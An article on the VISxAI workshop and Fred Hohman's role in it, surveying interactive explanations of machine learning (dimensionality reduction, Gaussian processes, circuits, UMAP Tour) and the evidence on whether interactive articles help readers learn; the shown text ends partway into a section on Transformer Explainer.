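# Fred Hohman and the VISxAI workshop on visual explanations of AI

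## The first VISxAI workshop and Hohman's part in it (2018)

The Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI) is held yearly at IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on data visualization. Its main submissions are web articles that use interactive graphics to explain how an AI technique works. The first edition took place in Berlin on October 22, 2018. Fred Hohman, a research scientist at Apple, sat on that edition's program committee and co-wrote one of its articles. He has helped organize every edition from 2019 to 2026.

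At the time of the Berlin workshop, Hohman was starting the fourth year of his doctorate at Georgia Tech, where Duen Horng (Polo) Chau and Alex Endert advised him. He had taken bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics at the University of Georgia, and he could not yet program when he arrived at Georgia Tech in 2015, according to Georgia Tech's *Alumnus Building Legacy through Dissertation; Mentorship* (2022). His CV gives January 2021 as his start date at Apple, a month after he completed his dissertation.

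Interpretability is research on what a machine learning model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. In his 2020 dissertation, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*, Hohman writes that this research is needed because what a model learns from data is often unknown both to the people who train it and to the people it affects. In *Gamut*, a 2019 study of how data scientists understand their models, Hohman, Head and colleagues wrote that the concept of interpretability "remains nebulous" and that tool builders therefore lacked guidelines they could act on.

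An interactive article is a web article with graphics or simulations that the reader can operate. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) describes the form as text interleaved with interactive widgets, usually in a single linear narrative. An explorable explanation, or "explorable", is an interactive article that teaches an idea by letting the reader change a working model of it. The founders of VISxAI used their own term, "explainable", for a visual and interactive explanation of an AI technique.

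### The call for explainables

Five researchers founded the workshop: Mennatallah El-Assady of the University of Konstanz, Polo Chau of Georgia Tech, Adam Perer of Carnegie Mellon University, Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and Fernanda Viégas of Google Brain. According to IEEE VIS's *Workshops* (2018), they wanted to start a call for explainables. They believed that visualization researchers, who already knew how to build visual narratives, could help explain AI systems whose complexity often hides how they work.

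The call went out on June 12, 2018, with a deadline one month later. In *VISxAI workshop CfP*, Strobelt (2018) invited blog-style posts and computational notebooks, which mix runnable code with text and charts, saying these formats would make the field's work more accessible to a general audience. Authors could use any template, provided that the narrative was visual and interactive and gave the reader a firm understanding of the technique. The suggested options were a post in the style of Distill (an online journal of interactive articles on machine learning), an article in Idyll, and a Jupyter or Observable notebook. Idyll is a markup language for interactive articles that Matthew Conlen helped develop at the University of Washington; an author writes ordinary text and ties variables in it to sliders and graphics. The organizers also accepted conventional position papers of up to six pages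 on the role of explainables, and promised to invite the best works to submit an extended version to Distill.

This was an unusual request at an academic conference. The organizers of a workshop on visualization for communication, held at IEEE VIS one day earlier, asked for short papers and for one-page abstracts with video walkthroughs, while VISxAI authors could submit the working article itself.

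VISxAI's *1st Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2018) also pictures three examples of what the organizers wanted from authors: *Why Momentum Really Works*, Gabriel Goh's Distill article on a method for speeding up training; TensorFlow Playground, a web page by Daniel Smilkov, Shan Carter and others where visitors build and train a small neural network; and FormaFluens, a data experiment by Strobelt and two colleagues. According to the caption, some such pieces explain general concepts of AI models, and others communicate what someone found by experimenting with a model. Only the second kind is close to interpretability in the strict sense, since an article on how Gaussian processes work, for example, does not explain what a particular trained system has learned. Much of the 2018 program was of the first kind.

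### The program and the keynote

The workshop filled one afternoon, with twelve talks in four sessions, five posters and a panel discussion. The subjects listed in VISxAI (2018) range from the internal states of recurrent neural networks to bias in machine learning, and include a classifier of handwritten digits that people act out. "Minions, Sheep, and Fruits" was a talk about metaphors as a way to explain AI and build trust.

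Been Kim of Google Brain gave the keynote on testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Many earlier methods explained an image classifier's output by marking the pixels that mattered to it. TCAV instead describes the internal state of a trained network through concepts that people use. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by the activity they cause in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction in that layer that leads from the random pictures toward the striped ones. TCAV then measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small move in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". A high share suggests that the network's classification of zebras depends on stripes.

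Kim also argued in her abstract that interpretability, unlike most of machine learning, requires studying how people take in complex information, especially when the users are not experts. She promised to end with open questions that called for the skills of visualization researchers.

Hohman did not organize this edition. His name stands on the list of 28 program committee members, which also includes Conlen and all five founders. With Conlen as first author, he wrote *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction*, which received an honorable mention for best paper, as did *Roads from Above* by Greg More, Slaven Marusic and Caihao Cui. The best paper award went to *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* by Jochen Görtler, Rebecca Kehlbeck and Oliver Deussen. (The authors' own research group in Konstanz labels that article an honorable mention, but VISxAI lists it as the winner.)

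The workshop involved a small circle of people. Seven of the 28 committee members had work on the program, and Chau, one of the founders, was Hohman's adviser and is named in the guide's acknowledgments. The honorable mention therefore shows that close colleagues thought well of the piece, but it is weaker evidence of how well the piece served the general audience described in the call. The reading logs that Conlen collected are more direct evidence of that.

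### The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction

Dimensionality reduction turns data with many features per item into data with few, usually two, so that a person can view it on a screen. *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) teaches the idea with about 800 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Conlen and Hohman wrote it for people who don't yet know why such methods are useful. The pictures rearrange as the reader scrolls between sections.

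The artworks are scattered at random at the start. The reader can hover over any of them to see its details, and a table introduces the word "feature" for the data about each work, such as artist, date and medium. The problem is that each artwork is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and nobody can see such a space.

Conlen and Hohman start with the simplest solution, reducing every artwork to one number, the average brightness of its pixels. The pictures then line up from the darkest at the top to the brightest at the bottom. This new, lower-dimensional arrangement is called an embedding. An optional aside gives the mathematics. A dataset is a matrix X with m rows, one for each item, and n columns, one for each feature. Dimensionality reduction produces a new matrix X′ with m rows but only d columns, where d is smaller than n.

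Next, the artworks move from a line onto a plane, and the reader gets a slider that changes the basis for placing them from brightness to age. As the slider moves toward age, recent works gather in the bottom left corner and older ones move away from them. This shows that the same data can have many embeddings and that someone has to choose among them. The reader will probably also notice how hard it is to find a useful mix of features by hand.

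Because of that difficulty, the last step provides buttons that apply three standard algorithms to the images. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. It takes little computation and can place new items in an existing embedding, but it can only combine features linearly. The second method, t-SNE, adjusts the layout over many rounds and tends to produce tight clusters. UMAP, which was new in 2018, is designed to produce similar pictures in less time and on larger datasets. Conlen and Hohman warn that it is easy to read too much into a picture made by an algorithm such as t-SNE, because the reader no longer knows exactly how much each feature counts, as they did with the slider.

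The sequence is well built except for the step from the slider to the algorithms. The slider uses brightness and age, while the algorithms use raw pixels, with each pixel as one feature. Because both the method and the data change, a reader cannot tell which of the two produced the new arrangement. The guide is also imprecise when it describes these algorithms as preserving distances. PCA attempts to do this, but t-SNE tends to keep close neighbors together, and the gaps between its clusters can mean very little.

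Conlen recorded 7,055 visits to the guide from 4,549 readers. In the slides for their Berlin talk, Conlen and Hohman described the audience as practicing data scientists, researchers and students who came from the workshop, Twitter, Reddit and the teaching site DataCamp. On desktop, 76% of readers reached the end, and the median time on the page was 116 seconds. On phones, where the design worked less well, 48% reached the end.

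Readers used the interactive parts less than the completion rate suggests. The median desktop reader hovered over four artworks and never touched the slider. Only about 5% alternated between moving the slider and inspecting artworks, which the text suggests as a way to check the dates. Conlen concluded that this part had been less effective than he and Hohman intended. Of the readers who reached the end, 41% never clicked a button to select another algorithm, so they missed the comparison that the article had been leading up to. The logs don't measure understanding, but two minutes is little time for seven sections and three algorithms, and many who reached the end must have skimmed.

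### What interaction adds: the Gaussian process example

The winning article is a good test of what an interactive graphic can do, because its subject has an exact formula to compare with. In the version Distill published the following April, *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (Görtler, Kehlbeck and Deussen, 2019) starts with regression, the task of fitting a function to data. Infinitely many functions can pass through a given set of points. A Gaussian process assigns a probability to each of them by treating the function's values at different points as random variables that jointly follow a normal distribution. A rule called the kernel sets the covariance of any two of these values, or how strongly they vary together. With many common kernels, the covariance is high for points close together and falls with distance.

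Suppose that, before any data come in, the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and that the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. Someone then measures the function at x = 0, without error, and obtains the value 2. What should they expect at x = 1? The two points are a distance of 1 apart, so their covariance is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Call this number k and the measured value y. The general formula for updating a normal distribution on an observation then shrinks to two short expressions:

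predicted mean = k × y = 0.61 × 2 = 1.21

predicted variance = 1 − k² = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The measurement raised the best guess from 0 to 1.21 and reduced the variance by a little over a third. The table below shows the prediction at x = 1 as the observation moves.

| Observation at | Observed value | Covariance k | Mean at x = 1 | Variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
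| x = 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| x = −1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| x = 0 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| x = 0 | 10 | 0.61 | 6.07 | 0.63 |

Moving the observation sideways changes both the mean and the variance. At x = 0.5 it is closer to the point of interest, so the mean rises toward 2 and the variance falls to 0.22. At x = −1 it is so far away that the prediction is nearly the same as before any measurement. Moving the observation up or down changes only the mean, because uncertainty in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel depends on where the measurements are, not on their values. Even a reading of 10, ten standard deviations above the model's expected value, leaves the variance at 0.63, though a person who got such a reading would probably start to doubt the model.

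The formula shows this, since y appears in the expression for the mean but not in the one for the variance. Görtler and colleagues point it out in one sentence below the equations, but a newcomer can agree with that sentence and miss how odd it is. The article's figure of two normally distributed variables makes it visible. The reader drags a handle to set the known value of one variable, which moves a cut through the joint distribution, and the curve for the other variable shifts without changing width. Other handles reshape the joint distribution itself, and a stronger correlation does narrow the curve. In the numerical example, moving the observation from x = 0 to x = 0.5 raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.88.

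In the later regression figure, the reader clicks on training points to activate them. The uncertainty shrinks near each active point and grows again farther away. Another figure has checkboxes for combining kernels. It shows that with a kernel like the one above, the prediction falls back to 0 outside the data, whereas people used to fitting straight lines expect a trend to continue. The trend continues only once the reader adds a linear kernel.

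A row of static plots could show each of these cases. An interactive figure also lets readers try cases the author did not include and see what stays fixed while something else changes. Readers have to use the controls to get these benefits, though, and the median desktop reader of Conlen and Hohman's guide did not move the slider.

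## What the workshop asked for and showed after Hohman became an organizer (2019–2021)

Hohman joined the organizers for the second edition, held in Vancouver on October 21, 2019. VISxAI (2019) lists him with all five founders, and he also stayed on the program committee. He was still a doctoral student. Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Frederick Hohman* (2019) dates his thesis proposal to December 2, six weeks after the workshop.

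According to VISxAI (2020), the same six people organized the third edition, which moved online from Salt Lake City during the pandemic, though Georgia Tech (2020) lists only five of them, without Viégas. By the 2021 edition, also online, Hohman was at Apple and El-Assady was at the ETH AI Center. VISxAI (2021) lists Perer, Hohman, Strobelt and El-Assady alphabetically by first name, then starts again with Chau and Viégas. This suggests that Chau and Viégas had moved to an advisory role, which would make Hohman one of four people running the workshop.

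### A stricter call for submissions

In the 2018 call, the organizers wrote that an explainable's narrative "should be visual and interactive", and from 2019 they wrote that it "has to be". The rest of the guidance on format stayed the same.

In 2018, researchers could submit a position paper about explainables without building one. The 2019 call dropped that category. Authors could send a traditional paper along with an explainable, but the explainable had to stand on its own, and the organizers warned that reviewers might ignore the paper.

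Suppose someone has built a web page that lets visitors probe an image classifier, and has written a short paper to go with it. The author would naturally put the demonstration on the page and leave the definitions, the reasons for the method and its limits to the paper. Under the 2019 rule, the author has to put all of that on the page or risk being judged by reviewers who never read it. Reviewers can judge the page as an ordinary visitor would find it, and don't have to give credit for an explanation that appears only in the PDF. This suits a workshop that wants to reach a general audience. But a page for newcomers has little room for experimental detail, so a reviewer who skips the paper may be unable to check whether the explanation is right.

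The organizers kept both changes in 2020 and 2021. The six organizers in 2019 issued that year's call jointly, and no known source credits the new wording to any one of them, so it may be a coincidence that Hohman joined that year.

The programs were small, with eleven talks in 2019, eight in 2020 and nine in 2021. Several speakers analyzed particular trained models, which few had done in 2018. In 2019, Jesse Vig presented an article on attention in BERT, a language model from Google, and Théo Jaunet and two colleagues showed what happens when an AI player of the video game Doom loses part of its memory. In 2021, Adam Pearce spoke about what language models have learned.

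### Olah's keynote and *Zoom In*

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, gave the 2019 keynote, "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks". In his abstract, he wrote that some of the great transitions in science began when a new kind of visualization let researchers study their subject at a finer scale, as the microscope did for biology. He wrote that visualization was starting to reveal "a rich world of interacting features" inside neural networks, and asked what would happen if researchers took that world seriously as an object of study.

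Distill published the full argument, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), on March 10, 2020, less than five months later. *Zoom In* notes that Olah had presented the ideas in his VISxAI keynote, and informally at two Canadian AI institutes, a neuroscience center and a private workshop.

A layer of a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, one for the activity of each neuron. Olah and his co-authors define a feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. It is often a single neuron and sometimes a weighted mix of several. Their simplest example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. To test this interpretation, they generated images to make one of these neurons as active as possible, and got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated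 one neuron, that neuron's activity gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. A weight is a number that sets how strongly activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in the next. The weights between a simple curve detector and a more developed one in a later layer form a five-by-five grid. The large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron activates when earlier neurons detect short pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces with the opposite orientation reduce its activity. A longer circuit detects dog heads, with one pathway for left-facing heads and a mirrored one for right-facing heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later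 neurons respond to both.

The article is more cautious than the keynote abstract, but it goes further by adding a third claim, universality, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative and their evidence for universality anecdotal, because it consists of a couple of low-level features that recur in several vision models. They also report that some neurons respond to unrelated things, a problem Olah's abstract leaves out. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 possible relations to interpret a single weight.

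People at VISxAI therefore heard the case for circuits from its main author before it was published, which is good evidence that the workshop was involved early in this line of interpretability research. The research came from elsewhere. Olah had begun in 2018 to use neurons' weights to trace how they work, colleagues at OpenAI extended that work, and he came to Vancouver as an invited speaker, outside the review process. The article's acknowledgments name dozens of people, including Hohman, Strobelt and several VISxAI authors. One of those authors, Stefan Sietzen, had presented a browser tool for visualizing features at the same 2019 workshop, and Olah and his co-authors thank him for detailed feedback.

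Submissions soon used related methods. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted feature visualization from images to text. This technique generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network.

### Inside one explainable: UMAP Tour

IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2020) marks two talks as that year's best submissions: "How Does a Computer 'See' Gender?" by Stefan Wojcik, Emma Remy and Chris Baronavski, and "Comparing DNNs with UMAP Tour" by Mingwei Li and Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona. Li and Scheidegger examined GoogLeNet, which Olah's team calls InceptionV1, and described their method in full a year later.

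*Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) examines how two networks that do the same job differ inside. Researchers often compare such networks with a similarity score for each pair of layers. Li and Scheidegger object that a single number cannot show which images the two layers treat differently.

They ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, through a trained GoogLeNet and recorded the neuron activity in every layer. A single layer can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per image. They averaged neighboring values to cut this to tens of thousands, then used UMAP, one of the three algorithms in Conlen and Hohman's guide, to reduce it to 15. UMAP finds which images are near neighbors in the original data and searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps them together. Two dimensions can be too few, though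 most people use UMAP to make flat pictures. In one middle layer, UMAP's error kept falling until the arrangement had eight dimensions, and in the final layer until it had 19.

Li and Scheidegger used the Grand Tour to show 15 dimensions on a screen. This older technique slowly rotates the cloud of points and shows a moving two-dimensional projection, which they compare to filming a spinning object.

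One difficulty remained. UMAP arranges each layer separately, so the same structure can come out turned in a different direction every time. Before showing a new layer, the page therefore finds the rotation that brings the new arrangement as close as possible to the old one, without any stretching. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The same calculation gives a similarity score:

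s(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖ / √(‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are matrices of the images' coordinates in the two layers, with one row per image, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, a measure of its overall size.

As an invented example, suppose one layer places a dog at (1, 0), a dog with its owner at (0, 1), a fish at (−1, 0) and a fish with an angler at (0, −1).

| What the next layer does | Score |
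|---|---|
| Turns the whole square by 90 degrees | 1 |
| Puts both dogs at (1, 0) and both fish at (−1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Puts the dog and the angler's fish at (1, 0), and the other two images at (−1, 0) | 0.71 |

In the first row, the alignment undoes the turn and nothing appears to move. In the second row, the top of the fraction is √8, or 2.83, and the bottom is 4. The third row gives the same score, although a layer that groups images this way would be useless for telling dogs from fish. Someone who can see the individual images will notice the difference at once.

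Clicking on a dot changes the layer, and the points representing the images move smoothly to their new positions. The reader can color the points by label, by the network's confidence or by its errors, replace them with the photographs, and drag a group of points to steer the rotation. When two networks are shown side by side, dragging in one view also rotates the other. Clicking any cell in the grid of similarity scores below them opens that pair of layers.

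A reader who steps through GoogLeNet's layers first sees images sorted mainly by color, then by content by the twelfth layer. There, dogs facing different ways are in different places, and human faces form a separate group, although few of the training labels concern people. Dogs photographed with people start near the human group, and a few move over to the other dogs between the twelfth and seventeenth layers. Fish held up by anglers don't join the other fish until the next-to-last layer. Comparing a middle layer of GoogLeNet with one from ResNet-50, another image classifier, gives a score of 0.810, and dogs, food and vehicles occupy matching places in both. Electronics, buildings and clothing form a cluster in GoogLeNet but are spread out in ResNet-50.

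Li and Scheidegger conclude that GoogLeNet takes the presence of people into account when it classifies other objects. The movement of the points is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because they did not remove the people from the photographs and check whether the classification changed. UMAP may also account for part of a cluster's shape. In four small networks, scores from the reduced data had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with a standard measure on the original activity, but this supports the comparison of whole layers more than it supports any one cluster. The evidence that the network distinguishes left-facing from right-facing dogs is stronger, because Olah's team found the same distinction with a quite different method. They read the weights of the same type of network and found separate pathways for the two head directions.

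### The route to Distill, and its closure

An interactive article at a workshop is hard for other researchers to cite, and a university may not count it as a publication. For this reason the founders had promised in 2018 to invite the best works to Distill. An author would extend the article and take it through the journal's review, and the published version would have a DOI, the permanent identifier used in academic references. The 2018 winner on Gaussian processes did this in under six months. An earlier project by Li and Scheidegger, with Zhenge Zhao, took longer. They showed the Grand Tour applied to neural networks at the first VISxAI, where it won no award, and Distill published *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) nearly 17 months later.

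The organizers dropped that promise in later calls. In 2019 they wrote only that the best works had been invited the year before, and in 2020 and 2021 that this had happened "in previous years".

On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that the editors might extend indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the statement. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. On some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and writing, then had to accept or reject the work of people they had been coaching. They also wrote many of the articles themselves, which critics took as a sign of corruption.

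The editors had also changed their minds about the need for a journal. They had founded Distill believing that a journal would earn academic credit for interactive work. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal would not persuade conservative ones. They believed the obstacles for authors were the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that such articles need. They cited no survey of universities, so their view of institutions is an impression from their experience as editors, and it may not reassure a doctoral student whose department counts publications.

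Distill's editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites or submit to "venues like VISxAI". The Distill template stayed free to use, and papers already under review could still appear. VISxAI authors could no longer go on from the workshop to Distill, which had offered intensive editing and a citable journal article. The news came four weeks before the original deadline for the 2021 workshop, and that year's call still included the sentence about earlier invitations. That October, Li and Scheidegger released their account of UMAP Tour as a conventional paper.

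### Ha on the web page as a research medium

The Distill editors named David Ha, a Google researcher who had published interactive articles on websites of their own, as a model for self-publication. Less than four months later, on October 25, Ha gave the VISxAI keynote, "Using the Webpage as the Main Medium for Communicating Research Ideas". Ha (2021) also spoke that year at a machine learning workshop called "Beyond Static Papers". The 2020 VISxAI keynote, by Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, had covered open-source libraries that make interactive explanations easier to build.

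Ha wrote in his abstract that people will eventually use machine learning models in devices and applications, so researchers now expect more than a paper. Readers can try a model on a web page and see its abilities and limits. He planned to present examples from his own and others' work so that listeners could decide whether a demo was worth the trouble in their own projects. Building one takes time, and he warned that readers may also use the model in ways the authors never intended and discover flaws, when the authors "may simply wish to report a score against a benchmark".

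A benchmark score is an average over test cases fixed in advance, so a model can score well and still fail on an input nobody thought to include. A public demo lets anyone try such inputs. Ha counts this as a drawback because he is writing from the researcher's side, but for everyone else it is a reason to want the demo. Exposing flaws also depends less on the typical reader than teaching does, since one curious visitor can type in something odd, find a flaw and tell the rest.

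## Hohman's case for interactive articles and the evidence that they teach (2020–2026)

A year before Ha's keynote, Hohman had answered Ha's question of whether an interactive page is worth the trouble. In September 2020, Distill published *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, an invited commentary by Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020). The other two authors were Polo Chau, Hohman's adviser, and Jeffrey Heer, who chaired Conlen's doctoral committee. Hohman and Conlen did the research and wrote the text together. They examined over sixty interactive articles by journalists, teachers and researchers, and matched the techniques in them with findings from education, journalism and human-computer interaction. They named VISxAI as one of the few outlets for such work.

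The argument is that interactive articles should teach better than print because they can more easily use techniques that experiments have shown to help people learn. The inference from experiments to articles is the weakest step, because a technique that works on its own in an experiment may do little in an article that most people leave within two minutes.

### Five affordances

An affordance is something a medium makes possible. The first of the five is connecting people and data. According to Hohman and his co-authors, readers who find a page attractive think better of it and stay longer, and both time spent and emotion predict how much people learn. Their example is a New York Times story on race and income that animates 10,000 men who grew up in rich families. Each moving point is one person, though a static chart could give the same numbers in less space. The evidence for this affordance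 is mixed. Researchers disagree about whether animation conveys information better than a good still picture, and person-shaped symbols have not produced more empathy than plain ones.

Making systems playful means giving readers a working model to experiment with. In Teachable Machines, readers train an image classifier in the browser with pictures from their own cameras. They learn by changing the examples and watching the result, and they need no special software or hardware.

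The third affordance, prompting self-reflection, has the most direct support. Students who explain material to themselves tend to learn it better, and a page can prompt them to do so. In the Times's "You Draw It" charts, readers see half of a trend line and draw the rest before the real data appear. Drawing the line makes them think about why it might rise or fall. An experiment on this technique found that people who drew a prediction remembered the data better. Showing them other people's guesses as well did not clearly add to the effect. In an interview for Storybench's *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*, Hohman called the gain in retention "moderate" and said this was a rare case of newspapers using a tested technique.

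Personalizing reading ties the material to the reader, which can increase engagement and learning. One climate article asks for the reader's birthplace and birth year, then shows how much hotter that town has become. Hohman and his co-authors also count control over pace as personalization, since people learn better from a lesson in short segments than from one continuous presentation.

Reducing cognitive load means hiding details until the reader asks for them. One web page shows the equation for the Fourier transform above a sentence in plain English. When the reader points at a term, the matching words light up, so the reader doesn't have to remember what every symbol stands for.

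### The dissertation and the Parametric Press

The commentary is also a chapter of Hohman's dissertation, in the last of its three main parts. The first two parts are mostly about tools for people who already know machine learning. One of them, Summit, is an interpretability tool in the strict sense, showing which features InceptionV1 relies on to recognize each type of object. For the tench, a freshwater fish, Summit shows detectors for fingers, hands and people, because most of the training photographs show someone holding the fish.

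In the third part, Hohman writes that people should not need a technical background to use machine learning, notice when it is wrong and correct it. His examples are the guide to dimensionality reduction and *The Myth of the Impartial Machine*, which he wrote with four others. In *The Myth of the Impartial Machine*, readers drag a slider to draw larger or smaller samples from a population and see how one extreme case distorts them. Later they make the training data more or less biased and see how the model's accuracy changes. Hohman titled this part "Communicating Interpretability with Interactive Articles", but these articles, like much of the 2018 workshop program, mostly explain how machine learning works in general.

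*The Myth of the Impartial Machine* appeared in the Parametric Press, a digital magazine that Hohman and Conlen started in order to publish interactive work and test their tools on real readers. In *Launching the Parametric Press*, Conlen and Hohman describe the first issue, which came out in May 2019. They received 34 proposals, accepted seven and published six, paying authors $500 to $1,000 each. The work took about three months.

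Unlike VISxAI, which asks authors for a finished article, the Parametric Press asked only for an idea, and its staff then helped with the code, design and editing. This opened the magazine to people who could not have built an article alone, including some who had never programmed. Omar Shehata, a programmer who wrote its article on the JPEG image format, told the editors he had wanted to write it for years but had lacked the support. The editors also learned that spending more time on graphics left them less time for the text and the rest of the site.

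Conlen and Hohman reported about 150,000 views of the issue. Hohman's dissertation reports more than 250,000 readers within a year for the magazine and their other interactive articles. These numbers are large for academic authors, but they don't measure how many visitors understood the JPEG format afterward.

### Objections in the commentary

Hohman and his co-authors raise most of the serious objections themselves. The first is that interactive articles take a lot of work to make. They compare making one to building a website, and note that just editing the text of their commentary would require copying its source code, installing software from a command line and editing HTML. They reply that teams can share the work and that tools such as Idyll reduce the programming, though they admit that Idyll gives no advice on where interaction would help.

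Conlen later built a simpler language, Fidyll, which produces an interactive article, slides, a video and a PDF from one source file. Each of three test articles took 82% to 90% less code, excluding narrative text, than three separate Idyll versions. Conlen and his collaborators made those articles themselves and had not yet watched outside authors use the system. Lines of code are a poor measure of how long an article takes to make, because much of the work is deciding what to show.

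Interactive work also lacks academic credit, a problem Distill's founders had hoped to fix. Hohman and his co-authors call for more outlets with clear standards and for grants that pay for communication. Ten months later, Distill, the most prestigious such outlet, went on hiatus.

Web technology changes quickly, and an article's code may stop working within a few years. The Parametric Press therefore attached an archive file to every article. The file stores the page so that a reader can replay it even if the original site is gone.

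A graphic that a reader must see and drag may be useless to someone who is blind. The commentary leaves accessibility as an open problem, suggesting captions, speech and data turned into sound. Fidyll can produce subtitles, narration and a version with little motion, but Conlen found that its synthetic voice often mispronounced technical words such as "Gaussian". He also wrote that adapting interactive graphics for screen readers was still a major challenge.

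The last two objections concern the central claim. Hohman and his co-authors concede that few studies have tested whether interactive articles teach, that large publishers keep their data private, and that laboratory results may not hold for ordinary readers, and they call for more research. They also report that the New York Times had found that only a fraction of its readers interacted with graphics, and had advised designers to rely on interaction less. Relying on a study that two of them had helped write, they reply that many readers, including those on phones, will interact when the interactive part is central to the article.

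### What readers do with the controls

In that study, *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web* (2019), Conlen, Kale and Heer logged what readers did in three articles made with Idyll. One was Conlen and Hohman's guide. Another, *Beat Basics*, taught two musical time signatures with wheels that play a rhythm when the reader points at them. The third, *How To: Tune a Guitar*, gave readers an on-screen guitar to tune. The logs cover about 72,000 sessions. The figures in the table are for desktop readers and come from Conlen's dissertation.

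| Article | Median time | Reached the end | Main interactive part | Less central part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played the beats | 54% used links in the text |
| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 78 seconds | 45% | Median of 42 tuning adjustments | 14% played an example of beat frequencies |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 116 seconds | 76% | Median of 4 artworks inspected | Median of 0 slider movements |

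Readers used the parts that an article was built around and often ignored the rest. The Times's advice is therefore too broad, though it fits optional controls well. The results for phones are less encouraging than the commentary's reply suggests. Only 34% of phone readers tried to tune the guitar. Just 6% tuned all six strings, compared with 23% of desktop readers. In *Beat Basics*, the median phone reader triggered the sound once.

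The high desktop figures also need caution. Pointing at a rhythm wheel or a guitar string was enough to make it sound, so some recorded interactions were probably accidents. Many readers came from Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News, where people choose what interests them, so they are realistic readers for this type of article but not a sample of the general public.

None of the three articles had a static version for comparison, and the researchers did not test readers. The guitar article's logs come closest to measuring a skill, because they show who completed the tuning. But a reader may have followed the on-screen instructions without being able to tune a real guitar the next day.

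### Enjoyment and the feeling of understanding

Hohman helped develop and study *CNN Explainer* (2020), which he published with Zijie Wang and six others. This interactive web page teaches readers about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are widely used to classify images. It runs a small CNN in the browser. Readers can follow a picture through the network's layers, open any step to see the arithmetic, or upload a new picture.

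The researchers watched 16 students use the page over video calls, asked them to think aloud, and had them rate it on a seven-point scale. The average rating was above 6 on every question except whether the page was easy to understand. One student searched the web for difficult pictures and found a pizza with bell peppers, which the network labeled "bell pepper" with a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" with 0.2. He guessed that a red dot had caused the "ladybug" label. Another uploaded his own photograph, got the label "espresso", and began tracing back through the layers to find out why.

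These two students were doing a little interpretability research of their own, which is the best thing in the study. But the researchers had no comparison group, gave no test, and opened each session with a five-minute lecture on CNNs and a three-minute tutorial, so this is not evidence that the page taught CNNs better than a textbook would. Some students could follow the calculations without seeing their purpose, including one who said he knew how to compute the layers but not why anyone would. Wang, Hohman and their colleagues wrote that they needed a controlled experiment to find out how the animations helped, and called for quantitative studies.

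More interaction can also confuse people. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds. Each of the 24 participants saw twelve mock-ups, covering three types of explanation in four formats. One format was static, another had a slider to hide less important parts, and a third showed labels or locations when the user pointed at something. The fourth let users edit the bird, for example by changing the color of a wing, and see how the prediction and its explanation changed.

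Participants preferred the labels that appeared on demand to the static version, and found that they made it easier to connect pixels with parts of the bird. This supports the commentary's point about cognitive load. Editing the bird is closer to the playful simulations that Hohman and his co-authors admire, but half the participants found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, and changing several parts at once made it hard to tell which change caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, participants usually changed one part and put it back before trying another. Six participants did use the edits to clear up a misunderstanding of the static explanation.

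Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in how well people felt they understood the model. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it shows that people can prefer an interactive explanation without feeling that they understand the model better.

### A controlled comparison

The best test of learning came from Hohman's former research group at Georgia Tech, without him. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Chau co-authored, presents a web page about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The page was shown at VISxAI in 2025. It runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the reader's browser. The reader types some text, watches it pass through the network, and sees the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word.

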